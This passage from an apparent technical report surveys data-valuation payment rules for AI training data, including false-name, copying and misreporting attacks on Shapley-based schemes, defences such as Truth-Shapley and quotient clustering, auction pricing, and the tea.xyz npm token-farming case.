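The example also proves that no rule can both pay exact Shapley values over registered names and be proof against false names. A rule that pays exact Shapley values must give A 1/2 when A uses one name, and must give A1, A2 and B 1/3 each when A registers as both A1 and A2. Registering twice therefore raises A's pay from 1/2 to 2/3. The example uses only scores of 0 and 1, so restricting the payer to very simple utility functions does not help.

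Yokoo and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same numbers. Their proof assumes only that parties that add the same value get the same payment and that the payments add up to the full value. Any rule with both properties has to pay 1/2 each in the first case and 1/3 each in the second, so replacing the Shapley value with another such rule doesn't solve the problem. The payer has to give up one of the properties or find out who owns the names.

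Splitting can also raise a contributor's payment on an ordinary learning curve, not only in the extreme case of a model that is worthless until everybody has joined. Suppose a model scores 8 with one batch of data, 12 with two, 14 with three and 15 with four, and the batches are interchangeable. A and B hold two batches each. B adds 12 if it joins first and 3 if it joins last, so it earns the average, 7.5, and A earns the same. If A registers each batch under its own name, B sometimes joins between the two, when it adds only 14 − 8 = 6. B's average falls to 7, and A's two names together earn 8.

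Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. They prove that, for data drawn from a single source, splitting raises expected pay whenever the average score U(s) of a model trained on s examples satisfies

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0

Each addition of data is worth less than the one before, and the drop gets smaller each time. Learning curves often flatten this way, so shell companies are probably a common temptation in data markets.

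Splitting can also reduce a party's pay. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies games in which each party has a weight and a group succeeds if its total weight reaches a quota. Suppose the weights are computing power, three parties have 2 units each, and pay is divided by Shapley value, so each party gets 1/3. If training needs all 6 units, a party that splits into two names of 1 unit each raises its share to 1/2. If training needs 5 units, the same split cuts its share to 1/6, and if it needs 4, the share doesn't change. In general, a two-way split can at most double a party's pay, but it can cut the pay by a factor that grows with the number of parties.

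Aziz and colleagues also show that checking whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case. This offers little protection, because the check is quick when the weights are small whole numbers, and a cheat can settle for a good split instead of the best one.

### When copying pays

A copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original, so only the first of A's names to join earns anything. With two names, A's data tends to arrive earlier, so A earns more if the data is worth more to a small group than to a large one. In the scans example, the second of A's names to join earned the money because both were needed.

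Suppose either A or B alone is enough for a model worth 12. The Shapley value gives each of them 6. If A registers a copy under a second name, the 12 is split equally among three names, and A collects 8. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the same case, with a seller's share rising from 1/2 to 2/3, and concludes that Shapley's fairness conditions are inadequate for goods that anyone can copy for free.

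Suppose that A alone is worth 10, C alone is worth 0, and both together are worth 16. A adds 10 if it joins first and 16 if it joins second, so it gets the average, 13. If A registers a copy, there are six joining orders. In the two where C comes first, whichever of A's names joins next earns 16. In the other four, one of A's names comes first and earns 10. A's other name earns nothing in any order. A's total is (2 × 16 + 4 × 10) / 6 = 12, which is 1 less than it gets without the copy.

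Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, give the exact change in Shapley pay when contributor i registers one copy:

Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / (n + 1)! ] × (n − 2|S| − 1) × [ U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) ]

As before, n is the number of honest contributors and S runs over the groups that leave out i. The middle factor is positive for small groups and negative for large ones, so a copy gives more weight to what i adds to small groups and less to what it adds to large ones. In the three-hospital example, A would raise its pay from 7 to 8.33 by submitting a copy of its own data, while C, the hospital with rare records, would lower its pay from 4 to 3 by doing the same. C is the only hospital that would not gain from copying.

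Han and colleagues prove that copying never lowers Shapley pay under diminishing returns, where a contributor never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it. Each further copy raises the contributor's total pay by less than the one before, and the total approaches what the contributor would be worth alone. In the case where either A or B is enough, A could approach the full 12 by making copies, leaving B with almost nothing.

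Near-copies earn about as much as exact copies, but they are harder to detect. If each altered version adds at most ε to any group that already has another version, then k near-copies earn at most (k + 1)ε more than k exact copies.

### Rules that do not pay out everything

The Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency, so the impossibility proof does not apply to it. Under the Banzhaf value, splitting in two never changes a contributor's total pay, whatever the utility function. In the scans example, A gets 1/2 with one name and 1/4 for each of two names. With k names, its total pay is multiplied by k/2ᵏ⁻¹, which is 1 for two names, 3/4 for three and 1/2 for four. The same factor applies to exact copies in any game. Leave-one-out is harsher, because a contributor that copies its own data gets nothing when the project can do without either copy.

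Splitting can be profitable again when the payer has a fixed sum to distribute. After A's split, the three raw Banzhaf values are 1/4 each and add up to 3/4. If the payer scales them up to add to 1, each name gets 1/3, which brings A's total back to 2/3. Aziz and colleagues also say the raw version is unsuitable for dividing a fixed amount, and in their six-unit game a player gains as much from splitting under the rescaled version as under the Shapley value. Bittensor distributes a set quantity of new tokens, so it would have to rescale the values.

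Copying causes problems even if the payer never rescales. In the case where either A or B is enough, registering a copy leaves A's total raw Banzhaf pay at 6 but halves B's, from 6 to 3. As Lee and colleagues point out, these rules also only discourage contributors from copying their own data. If A is the only supplier of data worth 12 and a stranger registers a copy of it, the Banzhaf value gives each of them 6, while leave-one-out gives both nothing.

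Han and colleagues design a "Robust Shapley value" that reduces the weight on small groups enough that, under diminishing returns, copying data no longer increases a contributor's payment. Total payments never exceed the value of the model but usually fall short of it. Contributors may reasonably ask why the payer should keep the difference.

### Paying for data points instead of names

The other property in the impossibility proof is equal pay for names that contribute the same value. A payer can drop it by calculating a Shapley value for each data point and paying each owner the sum for its points. An owner's total pay then stays the same whatever names it registers the points under. In the example with four batches, each batch is worth 15/4 = 3.75, so A gets 7.5 for its two batches however it registers them.

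Lee and colleagues call this the Faithful Group Shapley Value. They add a fifth axiom, faithfulness, to a version of Shapley's four. Faithfulness requires that a group's value not depend on how the others divide up their data. They prove that adding up the individual values is the only rule that satisfies all five.

To test it, they trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on 30 logos from each of four brands and asked it for logos of each brand. Paying each brand as a single player gave sensible shares. They then split each of the Google and Sprite collections into groups of 20 and 10 logos, without changing any images. For images generated with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone", Google and Sprite each received more than Vodafone after the split. Under the faithful rule, the shares stayed the same.

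Grouping can distort values even when nobody cheats. Lee and colleagues tried seven ways of grouping the 442 patients in a diabetes dataset by sex, age and body mass. When they treated each group as a single player, each of the three age bands was the most valuable under at least one grouping. The youngest band always came first when they instead added up individual values.

Calculating the exact value of every data point is infeasible, but Lee and colleagues found a way to estimate a group's total directly. The number of models to score grows only slightly faster than the number of data points, whereas adding up separate estimates to the same accuracy requires a number that grows roughly with the square of the number of data points. When a group is too small to train on, they add meaningless filler data to bring it up to a minimum size. This is another choice of the kind that Diehl and Wilson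 showed a valuator can exploit.

Yokoo and colleagues had already considered this approach, with skills in place of data points, and found that a party can gain by hiding a skill. Suppose party 1 has skill a, party 2 has skills b and c, and a project worth 1 needs a and either b or c. The Shapley values are 2/3 for a and 1/6 each for b and c, so party 2 gets 1/3. If party 2 hides c, then a and b are both indispensable and party 2 gets 1/2. Lee and colleagues' rule uses the same calculation, so it can reward a contributor for withholding redundant data. That may be a mild problem if the data is redundant, but the contributor decides what to withhold before anyone else has seen it.

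Paying per data point also fails to prevent copying, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because each copy counts as a new point. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) offers a partial solution for markets in which sellers supply columns of a table. It proposes paying sellers according to how much the trained model relies on each column, which removes the reward for copying and still pays out the whole budget. Lee and colleagues object that the type of utility function this requires is not always available.

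*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages each contributor's added value only over joining orders that respect known dependencies, such as an original coming before material derived from it. A pure copy then always joins after the original and adds nothing. But the payer has to know which data was derived from which, and a copier has an incentive to claim that its version is the original.

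### Grouping submissions by evidence

Burnat and Davidson propose a method for a payer who does not know the lineage but can recognise similar material. They call it a quotient method, after the mathematical term for treating equivalent things as one thing. It has five steps:

1. Compare the submitted items and link any two that appear to be the same. The evidence may be matching files, similar content, a shared source number, a licence or a watermark. Burnat and Davidson call the result an evidence graph.
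2. Put all linked items into one cluster. If item 1 resembles item 2, and item 2 resembles item 3, all three belong together even if 1 and 3 differ.
3. Replace each cluster with a representative, for example a single copy. Without this step, ten copies of one record could still influence training ten times.
4. Calculate Shapley values, or another semivalue, with the clusters as players.
5. Divide each cluster's pay among the names that contributed to it.

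When either A or B is enough, a payer who recognises A's copy puts both versions in one cluster. A and B again get 6 each, with A's 6 shared between A's two names.

The method fully protects against an attack if two conditions hold. The attack must leave the clusters and their representatives as they would have been under honest registration, and A's false names must together receive the same share of every cluster that A would have received under one name. The values and A's shares are then unchanged, so A's total pay is too.

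Neither condition is safe in practice, so Burnat and Davidson also prove a bound. An attack can change a contributor's total pay by at most

leakage + escaped value + drift + 2Kη

*Leakage* is the extra share of a cluster that A's false names get in step 5. *Escaped value* is the pay that goes to altered copies that look different enough to form their own clusters. *Drift* is the change in value of A's original clusters, which can happen if a copy displaces a representative or if new clusters change the game for all players. In the last term, K is the number of clusters and η is the largest error in estimating a cluster's value. Under a separate fairness bound, if merging items changes the score of each group of clusters by at most Δ, each cluster's value changes by at most 2Δ.

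Leakage depends on how step 5 works. If the payer wrongly puts A's and B's records into one cluster and divides the cluster's pay equally among names, A gets half with one name and two thirds with two, so A can again gain by adding a name. The payer can avoid this by dividing the pay in proportion to the number of distinct items each party supplied, provided it has a fixed rule for deciding who owns an item that several names submitted.

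Such a rule must rely on assumptions about ownership, because identical data from two accounts could come from one person who owns both or from two honest people who happen to hold the same material.

### What the experiments found

Burnat and Davidson tested the method on an artificial classification task. Eight contributors held 60 examples each, and the utility was the accuracy of a simple model on 200 test examples. One contributor cheated by splitting its data among three names or by spreading exact or slightly altered copies over two names. The table gives the cheater's total pay as a multiple of what it would have earned honestly, averaged over 50 runs.

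| Attack | Equal pay per example | Shapley over names | Raw Banzhaf over names | Quotient Shapley, similarity evidence | Quotient Shapley, true owners known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into three | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies | 1.77 | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies | 1.77 | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The quotient method removes the profit from copying, cutting the cheat's pay from 1.74 times honest pay to 0.96 times. It does nothing about a clean split, because the pieces have no content in common. Among payers using the quotient method, only one who knew the true owners kept pay for the split at 1.00 times honest pay. That knowledge would have to come from outside the data, for example from linked accounts, licences or identity checks. MELLODDY knew the owners from the start, while a permissionless project deliberately does without that knowledge.

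Equal pay per example, the simplest rule in the table, gives contributors no reason to split their datasets, but it rewards copying more than the plain Shapley value does. A hospital paid a fixed amount per record has the same incentive to copy records.

Clustering errors can make cheating more profitable than it would be with no defence. Burnat and Davidson added errors to a perfect clustering and repeated the near-copy attack, dividing each cluster's pay equally among the names in it. When they removed 40% of the correct links, the cheat earned only 1.13 times its honest pay. When they instead wrongly linked different contributors' data at a rate of 40%, it earned 2.46 times its honest pay, compared with 1.71 times with no defence. Even at a rate of 5%, it earned 1.20 times. Dividing pay by distinct items instead of names reduced the cheat's earnings from 1.80 to 1.38 times its honest pay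 when the rate of wrong links was 20%. A payer unsure whether two submissions match should therefore lean towards treating them as separate.

Detecting copies by similarity requires a threshold, and the right one varies with the type of data. Burnat and Davidson used standard models to turn images and news articles into vectors (lists of numbers), then measured how closely the vectors' directions matched, where 1 means the same direction. For images, thresholds of 0.90 and above stopped near-copying. For news text, thresholds up to 0.90 worked, but thresholds of 0.95 and above let a cheater earn 1.78 times its honest pay. The results differ because the text vectors have a magnitude of 1 and the image vectors about 28, so the same amount of added noise changes the direction of a text copy much more.

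They also propose a way to predict a safe range of thresholds before any payment. They tested it on STL-10, an image collection they had not used to design the check. The predicted range was 0.78 to 1.00, and every threshold from 0.80 up kept the cheat at its honest pay. But the attack earned nothing extra on STL-10 under the plain Shapley value either, because each contributor to the image tests held a different class of picture and nobody could replace anyone else. The attack was profitable only when the threshold was set too low, which doubled the cheat's pay. This test supports the warning about false merges but gives little evidence on whether the defence is needed for such data.

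All of these experiments were small, and a project with mostly unique data would have nearly as many clusters as items, so estimating the values would take a lot of computation. The guarantees cover only payments, so if a project calculates fair payments from the representatives but trains the final model on everything it received, the copies still distort the model.

### Making names expensive

A payer who cannot tell who owns a name can charge for it. Burnat and Davidson work out what this achieves when all parties are indispensable and the model is worth 1. Going from k names to k + 1 raises a cheat's Shapley pay by

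(n − 1) / [ (n + k − 1)(n + k) ]

With two parties, a cheat gains 1/6 from a second name, 1/12 from a third and 1/20 from a fourth. If each extra name costs 0.1, the cheat registers only one extra name.

A fee high enough to remove the gain from a second name would take most of an honest contributor's income. With ten parties, an honest contributor earns 0.1 and a second name adds about 0.082, so the fee everyone pays would have to exceed four fifths of honest income. That share rises as the project grows. A refundable deposit costs honest contributors less, but it also costs a cheat less unless the payer can prove a violation and keep the money.

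If influence depends on stake, the number of tokens a party holds, two accounts with 50 tokens each have as much influence as one with 100. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (2019) analyses rules that pay blockchain participants according to a measured resource. If pay is proportional to the resource, parties gain nothing by splitting or merging. If pay is proportional to its square root, a party with 4 units facing another with 4 can raise its share from a half to two thirds by registering as four names with 1 unit each. If pay is proportional to the square, splitting lowers a party's share, but two of three equal parties can raise their joint share from two thirds to four fifths by merging. Gauntlet applies an exponent to its ratings to discourage splitting.

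Proportional pay only works if the resource is expensive to multiply. Tokens and computing power are, but a dataset can be copied for almost nothing.

*Anduin* (2026) calculates the cost of such attacks in a related setting, a marketplace whose 813 buyers had spent $41,331 in total on services for AI agents. The attacker sought a high place in a reputation ranking rather than a share of the proceeds. In one ranking based on spending, an attacker could reach first place for a single transaction fee of $0.017 by paying itself in a circle. In another based on usage, first place cost $217,539 because it took 12.8 million transactions, but a place in the top 25 cost only $310. A small fee per action can therefore make first place expensive while leaving the places just below it cheap.

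### The tea.xyz flood

A large real-world case of this behaviour comes from open-source software in general rather than AI. The tea.xyz project rewards open-source developers with blockchain tokens. Many of the rewarded packages are on npm, a public registry of reusable JavaScript code. In October and November 2025, security researchers at Amazon's cloud division found a very large number of npm packages published only to earn these tokens.

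According to AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*, researchers switched on a new detection rule on 24 October and had found more than 150,000 packages by 12 November. An earlier wave in April 2024 had 15,000. The newly found packages came from several developer accounts, and each contained a small file linking it to a digital wallet that could receive tokens. Most had little code or code copied from elsewhere. They listed one another as required components in circles, which inflated the measures tea.xyz used to decide rewards. OSV's *MAL-2025-83130* (2025), the public record of one of these packages, describes scripts that automatically published more packages under random names.

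The flood combined false names, replication and near-copying on a far larger scale than any experiment with data valuation. AWS found no overtly harmful code in the packages, but they made useful software harder to find and used up the registry's storage and bandwidth. AWS did not report how much the publishers earned, so the case shows that people will attempt this for tokens but not whether it was profitable.

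The npm campaign also suggests that a fee meant to deter such publishing would have to apply to each package rather than each account. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* notes that earlier reports had traced about 80,000 of the packages to 18 accounts, more than 4,000 each. The publishers would have paid an account fee only 18 times. A fee for each package might have stopped them, but every honest developer would have had to pay it too.

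## Misreported data and misreported costs

Contributors can cheat a project even when its organisers know who they are. MELLODDY's organisers knew all ten companies, but they never saw the laboratory measurements that each company trained on, and they could not check what it had cost to prepare them. A payer in that position has to trust contributors about their data and, if it wants to cover their expenses, about what they spent.

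When contributors lie about their data, they change the test scores used to calculate payments. Lying about costs doesn't affect the scores, but it changes whom the payer buys from and at what price. A rule that stops one kind of lie may therefore not stop the other.

### Cheating in the valuation runs

After a federated project has finished its model, calculating leave-one-out or Shapley values requires training more models on parts of the data. The coordinator doesn't hold the data, so it has to ask the participants to train again. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out that participants have little reason to be honest in these extra runs, because a dishonest update can change the payments without harming the shared model.

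Suppose hospital A holds two blocks of records, a₁ and a₂, and hospital B holds one, b. The three blocks are interchangeable, and a model scores 8 with one block, 12 with two and 14 with all three. If the coordinator pays each block its Shapley value, each block earns 14/3 ≈ 4.67, and A collects 9.33.

A's total can also be written as a weighted sum of the seven scores. The score of the model trained on a₁ alone has a net weight of 1/6. It counts towards A's pay with a weight of 2/6, because a₁ comes first in two of the six joining orders. In one order a₂ joins second, after a₁, and the score is subtracted with a weight of 1/6 to find what a₂ adds. The score of the model trained on a₁ and b has a net weight of −1/6. It is added with a weight of 1/6 for the order in which a₁ joins second, after b, and subtracted with a weight of 2/6 for the two orders in which a₂ joins last.

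| Group | Weight in A's pay | Honest score | Score if A cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | +1/6 | 8 | 12 |
| a₂ | +1/6 | 8 | 12 |
| b | −1/3 | 8 | 8 |
| a₁, a₂ | +1/3 | 12 | 12 |
| a₁, b | −1/6 | 12 | 8 |
| a₂, b | −1/6 | 12 | 8 |
| a₁, a₂, b | +2/3 | 14 | 14 |

When the coordinator asks for a₁ alone, A secretly trains on both of its blocks, and a model that should score 8 scores 12. When the coordinator asks for a₁ together with b, A scrambles its records, and the model does no better than it would on b alone. A's pay rises from 9.33 to 12 and B's falls from 4.67 to 2, though the finished model still scores 14.

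Zheng and colleagues call this a *data overvaluation attack* and show that it works against any value that satisfies linearity, including every semivalue. Any utility function is a weighted sum of elementary functions, each of which gives one group a score of 1 and all others 0. Under linearity, a contributor's pay is therefore a weighted sum of the groups' scores, and the rule fixes the weights before anybody trains a model. A contributor gains by supplying better data than the coordinator asked for when a group's weight is positive, and worse data when it is negative.

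Under leave-one-out, A's pay is (14 − 12) + (14 − 12) = 4. If A spoils the two models that lack one of its blocks, its pay rises to (14 − 8) + (14 − 8) = 12. B's pay stays at 2, because A contributes all its data to the only run that affects B's value. If the total payout is fixed, B still loses, because its share drops from a third to a seventh.

In ordinary training on pooled data, the payer can prevent all this by running the extra training itself. A federated coordinator could instead hide from participants who else is in each run. Zheng and colleagues found that this isn't enough, because a participant knows which of its own blocks the coordinator wants and can use that to estimate the average weight. In the example, the two possible weights when the coordinator asks for a₁ cancel out, and A can still profit by always training on both blocks. The models without B then improve by 4 points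 and those with B by only 2, so A's pay rises to 10.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on seven tasks involving bank records, rents, images and text. Three participants held nine to eleven blocks between them, and in each of 15 repetitions one of them, picked at random, cheated. On average, the attack raised the cheater's leave-one-out value by 97%, Shapley value by 77% and Banzhaf value by 51%. These are symmetric percentages, which usually divide the change by the average of the old and new values, so a 77% rise takes the value to about 2.25 times its honest level. The rise in Shapley value ranged from 48% to 120% across the settings, and a 120% rise takes the value to four times its honest level.

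The cheating can also make the next model worse. When the coordinator used the inflated Shapley values to choose which blocks to keep for further training, the resulting models scored 5% to 8% lower on average, depending on the selection method.

### Truth-Shapley

Zheng and colleagues looked for a remedy by working out which weights give a participant a reason to cheat. When the coordinator asks a participant for only part of its data, any weight other than zero does so, and those weights must therefore be zero. When the coordinator asks for all of it, a positive weight does no harm, provided that the participant has nothing better to bring. If the payments must also add up to the score of the full model, a participant's total can depend only on the scores of groups in which every member brings its whole dataset.

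Their *Truth-Shapley* value follows this in two stages. The coordinator first calculates ordinary Shapley values with the participants as players. A alone scores 12, B alone 8 and both together 14, so A earns the average of 12 and 14 − 8 = 6, which is 9, and B earns 5. The coordinator then divides A's 9 between its two blocks with a second Shapley calculation, which scores each set of blocks by what A would have earned with only those blocks. A would have earned 6 with either block alone, so each block gets the average of 6 and 9 − 6 = 3, which is 4.5. A can still spoil the runs that use only one of its blocks, but this only moves money between its own blocks.

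Truth-Shapley keeps linearity and efficiency, along with weaker forms of symmetry and the null player axiom. Interchangeable participants get equal pay, and so do interchangeable blocks with the same owner, but interchangeable blocks with different owners can be paid differently. In the example, B's block earns 5 and A's two blocks earn 4.5 each, although all three are equally useful. Zheng and colleagues prove that no other rule has all of these properties.

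The lost symmetry gives A a reason to register each block under a separate name, which would raise its payment from 9 to 9.33. The Faithful Group Shapley Value of Lee and colleagues would remove that gain because it adds up the values of single data points. But in a federated project, that is the calculation A manipulated to get 12. A project that can check identities but not data should prefer Truth-Shapley, and in the opposite case it should prefer the faithful rule. A permissionless federated run can check neither identities nor data.

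Truth-Shapley is truthful only if each participant believes that its own full dataset is the best it could bring to any group. Zheng and colleagues argue that a participant with better data would already have used it in the shared model, because a better model earns more. But a hospital might have other reasons to keep its most sensitive records out of the shared model. If it did so and then used them when the coordinator tested it alone, Truth-Shapley would overpay it. Zheng and colleagues also don't consider participants who want to damage the model as well as collect money. The guarantee is also *Bayesian*, meaning that honesty gives each participant the highest expected pay given its beliefs about the others, but not necessarily the highest pay whatever they do.

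The attack did not change Truth-Shapley payments in any of the experiments. That follows from the design, because the simulated cheat had no reason to misreport and so trained honestly. The experiments do not test the assumption about beliefs, but they do show that Truth-Shapley performs about as well as Shapley when nobody cheats. Models trained on the blocks that Truth-Shapley ranked highest scored 63.8 on average, compared with 63.7 for Shapley.

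Truth-Shapley also requires fewer extra models than a full Shapley calculation. In the bank task, with eleven blocks among three participants, it requires 143 instead of 2,047. Its total still roughly doubles with every new participant.

### Raising a score during real training

Many federated projects avoid extra training by scoring the updates that participants send anyway. In each round, the coordinator can test different combinations of the updates on the current model and calculate each participant's Shapley value for that round, then add up the values when training ends. Because there is no separate valuation run, participants can cheat only through the updates that build the model.

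Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, studied whether one participant could do this without visibly hurting the model. They simulated ten participants training image classifiers together, where each participant had about 3,000 pictures from only some of the categories. They used three image collections (CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and SVHN, which contains house numbers) and three kinds of network. The cheat was the participant with the lowest score in an honest run. It added a small amount of artificial training data to its own, designed to make its update look normal and useful.

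Under the round-by-round Shapley score, the cheat moved from last place to between second and seventh in all nine combinations. Its share of total credit, which had been close to zero in eight of the nine, rose to between 7% and 17% (an equal share would have been 10%). The cheat also moved up under a leave-one-out score, though Gao and colleagues report that test for only one combination. Participants who already ranked near the top gained little, and adding more artificial data brought a larger share.

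Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the attack preserves accuracy is only roughly true. Compared with the honest runs, accuracy changed by between −4.4 and +7.1 percentage points. It fell in six of the nine combinations, and the average change over all nine was −0.7 points. A cruder form of sabotage, in which the cheat trained on wrong labels, lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points and barely improved the cheat's rank.

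Whether this counts as cheating depends on the case. The artificial data partly filled gaps in the participant's own data. In the combination where accuracy rose by 7.1 points, the participant may have earned its higher score, and a payer who wants a better model has little reason to object. With the same type of network on FashionMNIST, accuracy fell by 4.4 points but the participant still rose from tenth to seventh, so its score went up while the value of its contribution went down.

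Gao and colleagues tried only one defence, which was to discard updates that lie far from the rest. They treated each discarded update as an accusation of cheating. In three settings, only 0% to 2% of accusations were correct, and the defence caught the cheat in only 0% to 2% of rounds. Accusing one of the ten participants at random would have achieved 10% on both measures. The cheat's update looked more ordinary than those of honest participants with unusual data, so such a filter is likely to discard updates from the contributors who are hardest to replace.

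The attack may be harder to carry out than these results suggest. The published procedure estimates what a normal update looks like from the honest participants' updates, but the attacker described in the paper can see only the shared model. Such an attacker would have to rely on a rougher estimate.

In *ACE*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) had already deceived five methods of scoring contributions while preserving the accuracy of the final model. The attack exploits the fact that an update looks valuable if it resembles the combined update. A participant that has kept the last few versions of the shared model can predict the next one and submit an update that agrees with the prediction. Xu and colleagues tried six countermeasures and found them all inadequate. They also proved that the attack always works against scores based on the direction of an update. In the experiment by Pejo and colleagues,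 that kind of score correctly ranked five participants with increasingly corrupted labels, so a score can be accurate when nobody is gaming it and still be vulnerable to attack.

Another approach is to design the score so that a contributor expects to score highest by submitting honest data. Suppose a contributor has flipped a coin four times and seen three heads. A simple statistical model that initially treats every possible bias of the coin as equally likely would put the chance of heads on the next flip at 4/6. If the contributor submits its flips twice, the model receives six heads in eight flips and predicts 7/10. The payer scores the model on a flip that the contributor has not seen, using the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the result. The contributor believes that the chance of heads is 2/3, so it expects a score of −0.637 from the honest submission and −0.639 from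 the doubled one. The penalty is tiny, but any other distortion that changed the prediction would also lower the expected score.

*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) combines a truthful score of this kind with semivalues, for models that update probabilities as the coin model does. It presents the first proof that one mechanism can be both fair and truthful for such models. Because a semivalue also depends on what the other sources submit, the proof needs a further condition and establishes truthfulness only at equilibrium, where no source gains by lying if the others are honest. The mechanism also relies on test data that the sources do not know. This conflicts with Diehl and Wilson's advice to document the utility function openly, because contributors who cannot see the test data cannot tell whether the payer chose it to favour a particular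 contributor.

### Why a fair share is not a price

None of these rules accounts for what the data cost. Suppose each point of a model's score is worth 1 to the payer, and take the three hospitals whose Shapley values were 7, 7 and 4. Preparing the records costs A 1, B 3 and C 5. C would lose 1 by joining, so it stays out. A and B then produce a model worth 12 at a total cost of 4, which leaves a surplus of 8. Buying from A and C instead would have produced a model worth 16 at a cost of 6, for a surplus of 10. Under the Shapley value, the payer offers B 7 for records that cost 3 to prepare and would add only 2 to the model from A and C. The payer offers C only 4 for records that cost 5 and would add 6 to the model from A and B.

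The payer could try to correct for this by asking the hospitals what they spend, but that would give the hospitals a reason to lie. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?*, simulated a buyer who wants to estimate an average and can use estimates from three sellers. The buyer decides how heavily to rely on each seller by weighing accuracy against the sellers' stated costs. One seller had a true cost of 5 per unit of use, but did best by claiming 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments. The higher claim made the buyer use less of the seller's data, which saved the seller more in real costs than it lost in payment. Under Shapley payments, the false claim left the market as a whole about 8% worse off than an honest one.

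### Paying the threshold price

Suppose a payer needs one dataset, and sellers X, Y and Z can each supply an equally good one at costs of 3, 5 and 8 respectively. Leave-one-out pays all three nothing, because the payer could replace any of them. If the data are worth 12, each seller's Shapley value is 4, which covers only X's cost.

Under the second-lowest-bid rule, the payer buys from X and pays 5, the highest cost X could have stated without losing the sale to Y, so X cannot raise its pay by lying. Y could win by stating 2, but the payer would then pay only 3, X's stated cost, for data that cost Y 5. Z would lose 5 by doing the same.

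The American economist Roger Myerson worked out the general form of this payment in 1981. If f(u) is the amount that the buyer would take from a seller who states a cost of u per unit, and c is the seller's stated cost, the seller receives

c × f(c) + ∫ f(u) du, with u running from c upwards

The first term repays the stated cost. The integral is the seller's profit, which the buyer pays to get an honest answer. For X, f is 1 up to a cost of 5 and 0 beyond it, so the payment is 3 + 2 = 5. The formula works as long as a seller never sells more by stating a higher cost. Fan and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the buyer chooses the purchases with the greatest value minus stated costs. They also prove that no smaller payment both makes honesty each seller's best choice and protects every seller from a loss.

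The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, whose simplest case is the second-lowest bid, reaches a similar result by comparing markets. The buyer pays seller j

cⱼ + W − W₋ⱼ

where W is the surplus from the best set of purchases and W₋ⱼ is the best surplus available without j. In the hospital example W is 10, from buying A's and C's records. Without A, the payer's best choice would be B and C, with a surplus of 8, so A gets 1 + 10 − 8 = 3. Without C, the best choice would be A alone, with a surplus of 9, so C gets 5 + 10 − 9 = 6. B sells nothing and gets nothing. C now has a reason to join, and the payer spends 9 on a model worth 16.

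Fan and colleagues show that the Myerson payment is never larger than the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, and that the two are equal if the buyer can freely choose how much to buy from each seller, as they were in the simulation with the averages. They also simulated a developer choosing a mixture of text for a language model, where the sellers' shares had to add up to 100%, and the payments ranked as predicted. They drew the values in this simulation at random from a formula that links the mixture to the model's loss, so it checks the theory but doesn't estimate what real sellers would earn.

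Both payments take a lot of computation. The Myerson formula requires knowing what the buyer would have taken at every higher cost the seller could have reported. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment requires training a separate model for each seller, with that seller's data left out. *A Theory of Data Acquisition and Pricing at Scale* studies how to set prices when the buyer has too little computing power for the retraining needed to compute exact values.

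Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models*, defend a role for valuation in pricing. Sellers in their framework don't report their costs. Buyers use data valuation to decide what to buy, and sellers set the prices they expect to be most profitable given how buyers will respond. The valuation therefore limits the price. With X, Y and Z, the result is much the same as in the auction, because X can charge just under 5 without Y undercutting it. But X has to guess Y's cost to set that price, and a seller with no rival can charge almost the full value of its data.

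All of these payments also depend on the buyer knowing what it is buying. X, Y and Z were interchangeable in the example, but in an open market, a stranger who has copied X's data will win the sale by truthfully reporting almost no costs.

### Who pays for honesty

A payer who earns 12 from X's data can afford to pay X its costs plus 2, and the hospital project can afford to spend 9 on records that cost 6. The difficulty arises when contributors depend on each other.

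Suppose A's scans and B's diagnoses are worth 12 together and nothing separately, and that they cost 3 and 4. The surplus is 5, and it would be zero without either party, so the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments are 3 + 5 = 8 to A and 4 + 5 = 9 to B. The payer would have to spend 17 on a model worth 12. Each party could have overstated its cost by 5 without spoiling the deal, so each has to receive 5 above its cost to report truthfully, but the total surplus is only 5. Someone outside the sale would have to fund the gap of 5, such as a public sponsor or, in a token network, the existing holders, whose tokens lose value as the project issues new ones.

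When there are several buyers, Fan and colleagues split each seller's payment among them in proportion to what each buyer would lose if that seller left. They prove that no buyer pays more than it gains if the data have diminishing returns. They leave the problem open for data that are worth more in combination, such as the scans and diagnoses.

The buyer may also lie. A developer has a reason to understate what data are worth to it, and one that pays authors by attribution could do so by lowering their scores. Suppose a buyer values a dataset at 12 and its seller's cost is 5, and neither knows the other's figure. To make both honest and always reach the right decision, the buyer should pay the seller's stated cost, 5, and the seller should receive the buyer's stated value, 12. The buyer's payment then falls short by 7, the entire gain from the trade. Fan and colleagues prove that when both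 sides have private figures, no rule can keep everyone honest, leave nobody worse off, avoid a deficit and always choose the best trade. A rule that meets the first three conditions can miss almost all of the possible gains.

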